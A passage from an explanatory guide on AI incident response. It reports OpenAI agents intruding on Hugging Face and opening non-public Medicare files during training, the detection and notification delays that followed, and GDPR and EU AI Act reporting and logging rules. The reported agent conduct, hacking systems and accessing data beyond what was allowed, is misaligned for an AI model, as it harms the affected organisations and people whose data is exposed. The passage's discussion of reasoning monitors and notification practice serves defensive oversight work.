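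*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai at Reuters, instead puts the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July. The reporters may not have counted the customer enquiry. In both accounts, Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

On 5 July, six days before the intrusion, staff repairing an internal OpenAI system noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

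OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and didn't say how many false alarms the same monitoring produces. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) can't settle the matter. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, and their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. The account of later events comes mostly from OpenAI.

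In the Medicare case, OpenAI appears to have had no alarm. An agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that this happened during training and evaluation. OpenAI found the access only when it searched billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted to know why.

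Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the access. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI took another 30 days to notify the government, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Documents described by Information Age show that staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

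A better alarm could have shortened only the first 54 days. The rest of the delay depended on who had to be told, who could decide to tell them before every fact was certain, and whether anyone was reading the inbox. To prepare, the support agent's operator can keep and test an emergency contact for each shop. It should also record when each incident began, when someone noticed it and when the affected shop found out, because a single "response time" figure might not show a month-long delay like OpenAI's.

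OpenAI has since changed its position on waiting. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Infobae doesn't specify whether the 48 hours began with the intrusion or with its discovery.

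In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Infobae describes this as a decision to make incident reporting compulsory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes weaker wording, that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. The government hasn't published the review's findings.

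### Legal deadlines in the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must report a breach of that data to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must generally tell the affected people as well.

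The support agent's operator would normally be a processor, which handles data on behalf of the shops, and must tell the affected shop, as controller, about a breach without undue delay. A canary is not personal data because it describes nobody, but the fault that exposed it may well have exposed real shoppers' records. The 72 hours include weekends, so a shop that learns of a breach at 3 p.m. on Friday has until 3 p.m. on Monday. An unfinished investigation is no reason to miss the deadline, because the shop can send the details in stages. The 72 hours start only when the shop becomes aware of the breach, so the rule does not directly limit how long a breach can go unnoticed.

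The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

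A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that answers questions about parcels and refunds probably falls into neither group, but its operator may still want to keep logs for six months. That would have been long enough to find the Medicare access after 54 days, but not for the wider review that Kwon described in October 2026, which goes back to November 2025.
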